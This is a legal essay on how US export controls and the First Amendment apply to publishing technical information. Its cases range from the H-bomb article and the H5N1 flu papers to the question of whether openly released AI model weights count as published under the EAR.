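*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing system lacked these safeguards:

1. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
2. The court must decide promptly.
3. The censor must bring the case and prove that the law permits the ban.

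Without them, an official can suppress speech simply by delaying, and many applicants will give up before they reach a judge.

The ITAR's licensing system does not work this way. An applicant can appeal within the State Department but, as Karn found, cannot ask a court to review the department's decision to put an item on the Munitions List. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, argued in a court brief that the ITAR's prepublication review lacked the required safeguards. However, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that cities don't need the full *Freedman* procedure to issue permits for events in parks if the permit rules don't depend on what people will say. This gives the government a second reason to argue for the milder test, which might also free it from the strict deadlines and the duty to go to court.

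*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

### A missile contract with a French company

*United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) involved a Californian aerospace firm that agreed to give a French company technical help with a tape-wrapping process used for missiles. The State Department refused the export licences, but Edler sent the information anyway. A trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence, on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody, according to Judge Ely.

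The Ninth Circuit read the ITAR narrowly because it worried that a broad reading could seriously impede scientific publishing. Under its reading, the regulations covered only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific articles on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the regulations applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court said that the regulations, read this way, controlled the conduct of helping foreign companies obtain military equipment and were not an unconstitutional prior restraint. It ordered a new trial under that standard.

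*Edler* helped both scientists and the government. The court's reading left most research alone but allowed the government to license technical help to foreign arms makers. The court also said that an exporter has no constitutional defence merely because the data is publicly available in the United States.

### The Justice Department's warnings

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, was less confident than the *Edler* court. In May 1978 it told President Carter's science adviser that the ITAR's licensing of cryptographic information was unconstitutional. According to a summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the reason was that the licensing imposed a prior restraint "without meaningful safeguards". The office thought the State Department might fix the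 problem by adopting more precise standards and requiring the government to seek prompt court review whenever it refused permission.

The State Department's next draft did not include that procedure. Theodore Olson, who then headed the office, reviewed the draft in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). Olson thought the government could license an American who agrees to help a foreign company, because the information is part of a larger transaction that the government may control. He compared such an American to someone who agrees to help rob a bank and supplies the necessary information. He acknowledged that, unlike the bank robbers, a French company breaks no American law by making missiles in France, but answered that the United States can still control Americans who choose to assist.

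He also expected courts to uphold a licence requirement for sales material that contains technical data, because advertising gets less protection. But charging for information does not make it advertising. If it did, every paid author would lose protection.

Olson reached a different conclusion about speakers with no connection to a foreign enterprise, such as a university lecturer or an engineer talking with foreign friends at home. He wrote that the government generally cannot make them get a licence, even if they have good reason to think that someone will use the information abroad to make weapons. He based this on the difference between "conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing". He allowed an exception for a grave and immediate threat, such as giving an enemy important military information for current use against the United States.

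Later that month Olson applied the same reasoning to a draft of the EAR that would have required licences for the results of applied research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) advised that courts had never given scientific material less than full First Amendment protection. Olson did not think they would let the government require a professor to get a licence before telling foreign students how to overhaul certain computer chips. He suggested that the Commerce Department could regulate more broadly by punishing harmful exports afterwards and offering exporters optional advice beforehand.

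By 1984 the State Department had added an exemption to its draft regulations for foreign nationals employed full-time by American companies and universities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) found the draft improved but still too broad, because a researcher would need consent to talk to a student, a conference visitor or a friend. In a footnote, the Justice Department said it could not imagine any constitutional way to stop people from exporting information that was already public.

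In December 1984 the State Department deleted the ITAR footnote on getting approval before publication and said that its practice followed *Edler*. Hunger and colleagues later cited the deletion to show that the department had responded to First Amendment concerns. That history makes it hard to accept the department's 2015 statement that its authorisation requirement was "not new".

These opinions do not bind courts, and some of the regulations they criticised have changed. But government lawyers wrote the opinions for agencies that wanted broader controls, so the lawyers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the constitutional problem.

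### The H-bomb article

The government's best precedent for stopping a technical publication comes from the Atomic Energy Act, not export control law. The Act treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data", whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure.

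In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked it out from public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country develop the bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. Davis later reasoned similarly about gun files.

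The magazine appealed. Others were already working out the same ideas, and on 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of what the government wanted to suppress. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so its value as precedent is limited. It does show that a judge may find the Pentagon Papers test satisfied when the subject is a hydrogen bomb. That reasoning would be hard to extend to a paper on turbine blades. Warren also ruled under a specific statute after a hearing on a particular article, whereas an export licence requirement applies to thousands of documents before any judge has seen them.

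### Manuals for South Africa and files for China

George Posey sold unclassified aircraft data, most of which he got from the government under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In 1987 the authorities caught his associate at an airport with military manuals bound for South Africa by way of Argentina. Prosecutors charged Posey over that shipment under the Arms Export Control Act and the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. They dropped the arms export charge after a former official testified that the Defense Department regarded material released under FOIA as in the public domain. But the Anti-Apartheid Act had no public-domain exclusion, and the jury convicted him under it.

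In *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey, III*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Posey's conviction, reasoning that data can be harmless or valuable at home but dangerous abroad (Norris, 1989). In the court's view, if public availability were a constitutional defence, the government would have to purge American libraries of anything it wanted to keep from foreign powers, so letting it control only the export would protect more speech.

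That argument is much weaker now. In 1987 officials could leave a manual in an American library and still stop someone from taking a copy out of the country. A document on an open website is available abroad as soon as it is available in the United States, so the government can no longer easily restrict foreign distribution without also restricting domestic publication. *Posey* is still the clearest obstacle to the claim that the Constitution requires the public-domain exclusion, because the court upheld a conviction under a law without that exclusion.

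Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval contractor in California, gave his brother a disc of encrypted files about naval technology, including a quieter drive system for submarines and warships. Agents found the disc in 2005 as the brother was about to fly to Hong Kong. A jury convicted Mak, and the judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

*United States v. Mak* (Smith 2012) upheld the conviction. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the ITAR define technical data by its function rather than by viewpoint. The decision has limits as a precedent for publishing. Mak had not raised the First Amendment at trial, so he could win only by showing an obvious error. The jury also had to find beyond reasonable doubt that the information was not in the public domain. Smith relied partly on the ITAR's exclusions, such as the one for general scientific principles, to conclude that the rules burdened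 no more speech than necessary. Without those exclusions, the government would have a weaker case even under intermediate scrutiny.

Smith's choice of test is also open to question. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2015) argued that the Arms Export Control Act and the ITAR regulate speech according to its content, which would call for strict scrutiny. That year the Supreme Court said a rule can be content-based even if it defines speech by "its function or purpose", but in 2022 it held that such a definition is not always content-based. A rule still looks content-based if someone has to read a document to see whether it explains how to build a missile.

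### Expert help to designated groups

The Supreme Court came closest to addressing technical assistance in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute makes it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice.

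The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and that intermediate scrutiny should apply. The Court disagreed because the ban covered specialised knowledge but not general knowledge, so whether the group could speak depended on what it said. The Court applied a more demanding test but still upheld the ban, by six votes to three. It reasoned that even peaceful advice could legitimise a terrorist group or free its resources for violence.

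This decision makes Smith's milder test harder to defend, since the ITAR similarly separate weapon-specific information from general principles. But it also suggests that the government can win under a stricter test when someone knowingly helps a dangerous recipient. The Court stressed that Americans remained free to speak and write independently about the listed groups. Someone who posts a paper publicly is closer to that independent speaker than to someone who trains one of those groups.

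### The Berman Amendment

Congress has protected some exports of information by statute. The Berman Amendment of 1988, broadened in 1994, prevents the President from using economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. An American publisher can therefore sell a finished book to a reader in a sanctioned country.

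The Berman Amendment does not help someone who wants to export weapon designs, because it leaves certain export controls and the espionage laws in place. The sanctions rules also generally protect only material that already exists, so a report that an American writes to order for a sanctioned company may not qualify. According to the Harvard Law Review, the EAR have no equivalent of the amendment. That is a problem for a company that sued over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic by arguing that AI models are informational materials, because the letter relied on export control law, not on sanctions.

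### If Congress repealed the exclusions

Some supporters of the exclusions treat them as constitutionally required. To test this, suppose Congress ordered both agencies to delete the exclusions and require licences for all controlled information, public or not.

Export controls would be most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if applied to an author who wants to post an unclassified paper on an open website. This would be a prior restraint on a speaker with no foreign partner, which the Justice Department considered generally unconstitutional in 1981. If a court applied the Pentagon Papers test, the government would need evidence that the paper would cause grave and immediate harm. It could seldom provide such evidence for a paper on a civil laser or an engine part.

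A professor who discusses unpublished results with a foreign student would also have a good case, although a weaker one if the student works for a foreign arms company. The professor's case would be weaker still if she had agreed to secrecy in a contract.

The authorities conflict over whether the government may restrict someone from emailing an old journal article to a reader abroad. In 1984 the Justice Department could not imagine a valid restriction, but five years later Norris upheld one in *Posey*. A court could reconcile the two by confining *Posey* to private sales. The sender's better argument is that a licence requirement achieves almost nothing once foreigners can get the article themselves, so it should have difficulty passing even intermediate scrutiny.

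The government would usually win against a company that sends unpublished blueprints to a foreign missile maker. It could defend the controls in such a case without relying on the exclusions, because the courts in *Edler*, *Posey* and *Mak* all upheld controls on private transfers.

A court might therefore read the new law narrowly, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Edler*, instead of striking it down. The Constitution probably requires broad freedom to publish unclassified information, but these cases don't require the ITAR's eight routes into the public domain or the exact EAR test. Congress could also give licence applicants the *Freedman* safeguards, or replace licensing with punishment after publication. Either would be easier to defend than applying the current ITAR procedure to every author.

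The hardest case would be an engineer who posts a weapon design on an open website because a foreign buyer has paid for it. The post makes the design public, but it also fulfills a private agreement. Olson's reasoning would let the government act against the engineer for helping the buyer, without giving it the same power over a stranger who later shares the page.

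## How do the exemptions apply to research on pathogens, chemical weapons and nuclear technology?

An unclassified paper on a dangerous virus is no longer subject to the EAR once its author publishes it. BIS still controls some encryption software and files for making guns after publication, but it has no such rule for hazardous science. The United States controls such information mainly through secrecy laws for nuclear weapons and funding conditions for pathogens. The European Union has similar exclusions, but in 2012 the Dutch government decided that they did not cover a paper on bird flu and required its author to get an export licence.

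### Papers, samples and unpublished methods

The Commerce Control List covers many pathogens, toxins and chemicals that could be used in weapons, some of the equipment for making them, and the related technology. Many of these controls come from the Australia Group, a group of countries that has coordinated controls on biological and chemical exports since 1984. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports that the group decided in 2002 to control transfers of knowledge as well as goods.

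Suppose a microbiologist in Georgia publishes an unclassified paper on how a listed bacterium survives in soil. She can email the paper to Brazil or explain it to a visitor from China. She may need a licence to send a culture of the bacterium or a laboratory procedure she has decided not to publish. While she is still writing the paper, the fundamental research exclusion covers her results if she is free to publish everything.

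Chemical weapons are slightly different because the Munitions List covers nerve agents and some other chemical agents, which puts their technical data under the ITAR. A chemist with an unclassified paper on one of these agents has to use one of the eight routes into the public domain, so posting it on a personal website is not enough.

The control lists do not always make clear which organisms they cover. In *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, Millett and Rutten (2020) argued that defining pathogens by taxonomy and genetics created unnecessary ambiguity about whether the lists covered SARS-CoV-2. This ambiguity matters for samples and unpublished methods, but not for published papers.

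### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, H5N1 bird flu was devastating flocks. It had infected few people but killed more than half of them, and scientists worried that it might evolve to spread from person to person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two teams to study whether it could. Ron Fouchier's team was at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's was at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, working with the University of Tokyo. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research.

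Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to review both. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power to enforce this. Early in 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

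Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 came to the opposite conclusion and called for full publication. They thought the findings would help countries watch for a pandemic strain. According to Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, they considered giving the sensitive details only to people with a legitimate need for them, but thought this would take too long to set up.

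At the end of March the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and, by twelve votes to six, Fouchier's after some further clarification. Charatsis infers that the revisions mostly changed the terminology and stressed the benefits. If so, the papers had changed less than the board's view of their risks and benefits.

The Dutch government had told parliament in March that anyone sending the virus, or detailed information about it, outside the EU needed an export licence. Enemark notes that no European government had ever required a scientist to get an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. Fouchier said he would submit his manuscript without one. A ministry spokeswoman said he could then face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law,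 publish H5N1 study*.

Fouchier applied for the licence under protest on 24 April 2012, the day after the government held an international expert meeting on the research. The government granted the licence without conditions on 27 April. The minister, Henk Bleker, said he had weighed the freedom to publish, health and safety, and considered the US board's advice, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. *Science* published the paper in June, about a month after Kawaoka's appeared online.

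The licence did little to keep the information inside Europe, because *Science*, the NIH and the US board had all seen a version of the manuscript months before Fouchier applied.

### What the EU notes say

The EU's list of dual-use items begins with general notes that limit its controls on technology. In the current list, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), these notes exempt basic scientific research, public-domain information and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no changes to the notes.

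The glossary in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) defines information as in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". As in the EAR, copyright does not count as a restriction. But the definition has no example for manuscripts being submitted to a journal, and "has been made available" does not easily fit an unpublished paper.

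A researcher publishing a new paper therefore has to rely mostly on the European exclusion for basic scientific research. It covers work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The exclusion depends on the purpose of the research, whereas the US test in section 734.8 depends on whether researchers are free to publish it.

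### The Haarlem court and the appeal

The Erasmus Medical Centre challenged the licence requirement in the district court in Haarlem, which ruled in September 2013. Both sides accepted that the EU list covered H5N1 and the technology for it, so the case depended on the two exclusions.

Fouchier's side argued that he had studied the basic genetics of how flu spreads through the air, with no particular application in mind. It also argued that the paper was in the public domain because his methods were already in the scientific literature. The government replied that each stage of the work had a practical objective, whatever the overall purpose, and that using known methods did not make the results known.

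The court agreed with the government on both points. It held that the exclusions should be read narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It found that making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal and that the team's choices had led to new results. It accepted that licensing could delay publication and harm science, but gave more weight to preventing proliferation. Fouchier's side also warned that other EU countries would not require a licence for the same work, but the court dismissed this as hypothetical.

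The ruling on the public domain is persuasive, because a journal would have had little reason to publish the paper if the public already knew what was in it. The ruling on basic research is harder to defend. The definition depends on the work's primary purpose, and almost every experiment has a practical objective in the narrow sense of making something happen in the laboratory. If such an objective were enough to disqualify the work, the exclusion would cover little except theory and observation.

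Fouchier's own statements had weakened his case, though. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, pointed out in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had sometimes described his aim as preventing bird flu or finding vaccines, which are clearly practical goals.

On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment. Fouchier had received his licence without restrictions, so a ruling could not improve his position, and the court would not decide the question just to guide future cases. In its view, the district court should not have heard the case. The appeal court did not rule on whether the research was basic or whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

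The ruling left the Dutch export control system intact, as the government told parliament, but did not endorse it. According to van der Bruggen, scientists and their lawyers generally thought that scientists still had to apply for a licence. To test that requirement in court, a scientist would have to sue before applying or after being refused a licence, and few would want to delay an important paper for years to do that.

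The Haarlem reading could produce a lot of paperwork if other governments adopted it. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. Charatsis also asks who the exporter is when an author, an editor and several referees in different countries all handle the same manuscript, and who the "end-user" of a published article is. Licensing forms are designed for exports to a known recipient, which a journal article does not have.

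### The same manuscript in Atlanta

Suppose an American virologist at a university in Atlanta had written Fouchier's paper and wanted to send it to a journal in London. The manuscript is unclassified, and the virologist has accepted no restrictions on publishing it. Under section 734.7(a)(5) of the EAR, the manuscript counts as published when the virologist submits it, so the virologist doesn't need a licence. BIS gave the same answer in its 2012 guidance.

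The Haarlem court's objection that the work had a practical aim would not matter under the EAR either. The exclusion for fundamental research can cover work with a practical aim, so a project to develop a flu vaccine can qualify.

The result would change if the virologist followed the US board's first recommendation and left out the sensitive details. Under BIS's rule on withheld results, those details would become subject to the EAR. Sending them privately to people who need them, such as staff at a public health laboratory in Indonesia, might then require a licence, although publishing them openly would not.

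### Nuclear technology

The Department of Energy controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology under 10 CFR part 810. The rule implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act that bars people from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without the energy secretary's authorisation. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, including enriched uranium. Part 810 covers technology and assistance for nuclear power plants, research reactors and some stages of making and reprocessing fuel. The department says a transfer can consist of "knowledge and expertise", so a conversation can count as a transfer.

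Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Controls* says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and BIS may also regulate what researchers send, depending on what it is.

Some transfers under part 810 have a general authorisation, so nobody has to apply for permission. Under eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, these include work at facilities in a list of approved countries, provided that it involves no sensitive nuclear technology. Other transfers need specific permission.

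Part 810 has its own exclusions for "publicly available information, publicly available technology, or the results of fundamental research", according to the US Department of Energy's *Part 810 frequently asked questions*. Before 2015 the rule generally authorised transfers of public information. Since then, according to the National Law Review, the rule has not applied to them. The change probably made little difference to someone emailing a journal article, who did not have to apply for permission before 2015 either.

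The exclusions cover information, but part 810 also controls assistance. A nuclear engineer in the United States can send a foreign utility published papers on reactor cooling. If the utility hires her to apply them to its own reactor, she is also providing her judgement, and she would be unwise to assume that the exclusion covers that. The ITAR's controls on defence services raise the same problem.

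The Atomic Energy Act treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the start, and Part 810 does not deal with it. The government invoked the Act against *The Progressive* in 1979. Congress has not passed a comparable law for biology or chemistry, so a biologist who works out something dangerous without government money or classified information can generally publish it.

### Funding conditions

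For pathogens, the government has mostly tried to influence which experiments researchers do. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the White House issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" on 29 March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute. The term means life science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. More policies followed in 2014 and 2017.

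Critics thought these policies were too weak. Reason (2025) reports that the federal panel set up to vet the riskiest projects reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them.

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement for that policy and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which previous policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

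The replacement came out on 20 July 2026. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts research by its likely results instead of using a list of organisms:

- The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all.
- It can fund research that might produce a dangerous result only after an independent body has reviewed the plans and made a recommendation.
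- It will not fund life science research in "countries of concern", or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue the guidance and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

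The policy expressly leaves the EAR and the ITAR unchanged. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, says the policy is also "not intended to impede" researchers who want to publish basic or applied work. But the policy says that institutions "will avoid" releasing information that compromises national security. A project's safety plan, which becomes a condition of its funding, can also include ways of managing information, such as telling journals about the work before submitting a paper.

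If such a condition only requires the team to warn the journal, the researchers are still free to publish. If it lets the funding agency block a result, the team has accepted a national security restriction, and that result could become subject to the EAR until the team has met the condition and is free to publish. Universities should therefore read these plans as carefully as they read a sponsor's secrecy clause.

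If the policy had been in force when Fouchier and Kawaoka applied for funding, the NIH probably could not have supported their experiments as they carried them out. Both produced a more transmissible form of a deadly virus, which is one of the results the policy lists. But a private foundation could still have paid for the same work, and the researchers could have published it. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar safeguards, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take legislation.

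The policy also leaves out synthetic nerve agents, because it covers only biological agents and the toxins that come from them. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

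### What journals have done

Journal editors can refuse a paper for any reason, without a statute or a licensing office. In 2002 *Science* published an account of how American scientists made live polio virus from genetic material bought by mail order, and a congressman accused it of publishing a "blueprint" for terrorists. In 2005 *Science* and *Nature* published research on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic after the US biosecurity board had advised that the benefits outweighed the risks. The journals also published the H5N1 research.

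That record leaves out papers that authors withdrew or never submitted, so it does not prove that editors are careless. But journals have an incentive to publish striking results, and authors can submit rejected papers elsewhere or post them online. The 2026 policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, but does not require them to.

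### Should the papers have been free?

The main argument for publishing the H5N1 papers is that people defending against the virus needed them. Fouchier wanted health officials in affected countries to know which genetic changes to look for, so that they could stamp out an outbreak aggressively if those changes appeared. He also argued that terrorists had much easier options than recreating his virus, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. More recently, *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argued that scientists cannot judge the danger of circulating viruses by studying only the forms that already exist.

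The opposing argument is that defenders have to use the knowledge in many countries, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, and nobody can withdraw the paper after it is published. A laboratory that repeats the experiment for good reasons might also have an accident. Both the risks and the benefits are hard to estimate. In 2012 both sides relied mostly on expert judgement, which explains how the US board could move from a unanimous vote for redaction to a majority for publication in about three months.

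The argument for openness is much stronger for some parts of a paper than for others. A surveillance laboratory needs to know what to look for, but not necessarily how to make the virus. Enemark proposes that a government unsure about publication could license the authors to send their findings only to selected recipients. This would have suited the H5N1 papers better than a choice between full publication and a ban. Choosing the recipients fairly would still be difficult, especially in the poorer countries where outbreaks were most likely, as would stopping a document with hundreds of readers from leaking.

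There is a good case for not allowing a few experiments to go ahead, but a weaker one for using export law to suppress results. By the time Fouchier applied for his licence, he had made the virus, announced it at a conference and sent the details to the United States. A review before he received funding could have changed or stopped the experiment. Van der Bruggen and the Dutch academy of sciences recommended something similar, an independent commission to advise scientists from the funding stage onwards. The Dutch government rejected the commission in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

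## Do openly released AI model weights count as published?

Openly released model weights almost certainly count as published under the EAR if anyone can download them and pass them on. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and with the model's architecture they are enough to run it. Only one US export rule has specified how the exclusion for published information applies to weights, and BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The general test in section 734.7 remains, but neither BIS nor a court appears to have applied it to the licences that developers attach to their models.

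### The rule that dealt with weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It created a control list category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, and BIS used the total as a rough measure of what a model can do. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would normally have refused licences for most countries.

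BIS gave two reasons for controlling the weights. Someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and they are so easy to copy that a single leak could put the model permanently in a terrorist group's hands.

The control did not cover:

1. weights "published" as section 734.7(a) defines the term;
2. published weights that someone had trained further, if the extra training took no more than 2×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher;
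3. closed models that took less training than it would take to match the best published model.

If matching the best published model had taken 2×10^26 operations, a company could have downloaded that model, trained it with up to 5×10^25 more operations, kept the result secret and sent it abroad without a 4E091 licence. A rival's closed model that took 1.5×10^26 operations would also have escaped the control, because a thief would have had no reason to steal it when a better model was freely available. American controls therefore depended on what anyone published anywhere, and a Chinese laboratory could have loosened them by releasing a stronger open model.

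The Bureau of Industry and Security said that not controlling open weights was consistent with its general practice. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights helped small groups that study AI safety or build products such as translation tools. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but only "for now". The gap between open and closed models is a weaker argument today. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight releases as landing "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier.

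Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but they never had to. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that month that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mostly about chips.

### What the rescission left in place

Published weights were outside the EAR in 2024 without an AI rule, and they still are. 4E091 relied on an exclusion that already existed. Some commentary overstates its role. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), for example, says that open-weight models had avoided export restrictions through 4E091.

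Section 734.7 does not mention AI, but it covers both technology and software, so it makes little difference whether model weights are technology or software. BIS put them in a category for technology. The special rules that keep some published encryption software and gun files under the EAR do not describe model weights.

The end of 4E091 also made it less important whether weights are published. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, but no other entry on the Commerce Control List plainly covers the weights of a general-purpose model, so most are probably EAR99. A developer can send EAR99 weights to most of the world without a licence. Publication still matters if the recipient is in an embargoed country, is on the Entity List or plans a prohibited use. It also matters if BIS sends an "is informed" letter, which cannot cover published weights.

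### Licences, gates and private releases

A model is "open-weight" if people can download its weights. The EAR test for published information also requires that there be no restrictions on passing the weights on, so an open-weight model does not automatically qualify. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wrongly claims that every open-weight model does, and gives Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen as examples.

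**A permissive licence**, such as the MIT licence, is the easy case. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice with it, a condition that does not limit who can receive a copy. If a developer posts weights on an open website under the MIT licence, BIS seems to have little basis for objecting.

**Limits on use** probably don't stop weights from counting as published. Suppose a licence lets anyone download and share the weights but forbids using them to build weapons or spy on people. The weights can still reach the whole public, even if every copy must carry the same terms. Meta's licences for its Llama models have had use limits of this kind, and have also required the very largest companies to get separate permission from Meta. That requirement probably doesn't matter either, because it binds those companies rather than the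 person who gives them a copy.

A licence that forbids users to give the weights to competitors, or to anyone in a named country, on its face restricts further dissemination, even if the public can download the weights freely. So does a licence that lets anyone download the weights but forbids sharing them.

A developer's best argument is that licence terms restricting the sharing of weights rest on copyright, which BIS does not consider a relevant restriction. But BIS's view suits articles better than weights, because a reader who may not copy an article can still explain it to others, while passing on billions of numbers requires copying them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. If it doesn't, the licence is just a contract, and a contract not to share information looks a lot like a non-disclosure agreement.

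Perversely, a developer might forbid users to pass the weights to embargoed countries in order to comply with export law, and thereby lose the exclusion that would have made the ban unnecessary. A general reminder to obey export laws is safer. BIS does not treat such reminders in research contracts as specific national security controls, and it would be odd to treat them more strictly in a release of model weights.

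A click-through gate probably doesn't stop weights from counting as published if anyone who accepts the terms gets the file. It resembles a subscription that any individual can buy, which the EAR expressly treat as a form of publication. If the developer reads each request and can refuse it, the weights may not be available to the public. The developer has a good argument that they are if it turns away only obviously false names, but not if it admits only people it trusts. The doubt would disappear if an approved user lawfully reposted the weights on an open site, because everyone could then get them without the developer's approval.

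Weights shared only with **selected researchers**, such as twenty outside testers who promise not to share them, are not published. A laboratory that plans to release the weights openly afterwards might rely on the EAR's provision for unpublished material sent to people doing fundamental research. That provision lists datasets and algorithms, but not weights, and refers to material that its author intends to make public "if accepted for publication", whereas an open release has no editor to accept it. If a tester leaked the weights, it would be unclear whether they counted as published, as it is for a stolen design posted online.

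No authority has decided any of these cases. A developer with serious doubts could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but using a permissive licence is simpler.

The answers also differ under the ITAR. If a defence contractor trained a model whose weights amounted to technical data on a missile, posting them online without government approval would not put them in the public domain, whatever the licence terms.

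### Training code and later versions

Publishing a model's weights removes only the weights from the scope of the EAR. If the developer keeps its training code, data selection method or an earlier version of the model private, those remain subject to the EAR, as do technical details, such as furnace settings, that a patent leaves out. The unpublished code, method and earlier model are probably EAR99 too in most cases, so the developer could usually share them with a foreign employee without a licence. If it also posts the training code, the ordinary rule for published software applies to that code, with special conditions for encryption.

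Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, produces new weights. If a company in Boston downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on its own engineering records, the original is still published, and the company can send it to Brazil without checking the rest of the EAR. The fine-tuned version is not published until the company makes it public. BIS similarly treats a private product that incorporates open-source encryption code as a new item.

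The Diffusion Rule's allowance for extra training would not have changed this. It removed lightly fine-tuned models from 4E091, but not from the EAR as a whole. The allowance ended along with 4E091, but the Boston company is no worse off, because the 4E091 licence requirement no longer exists.

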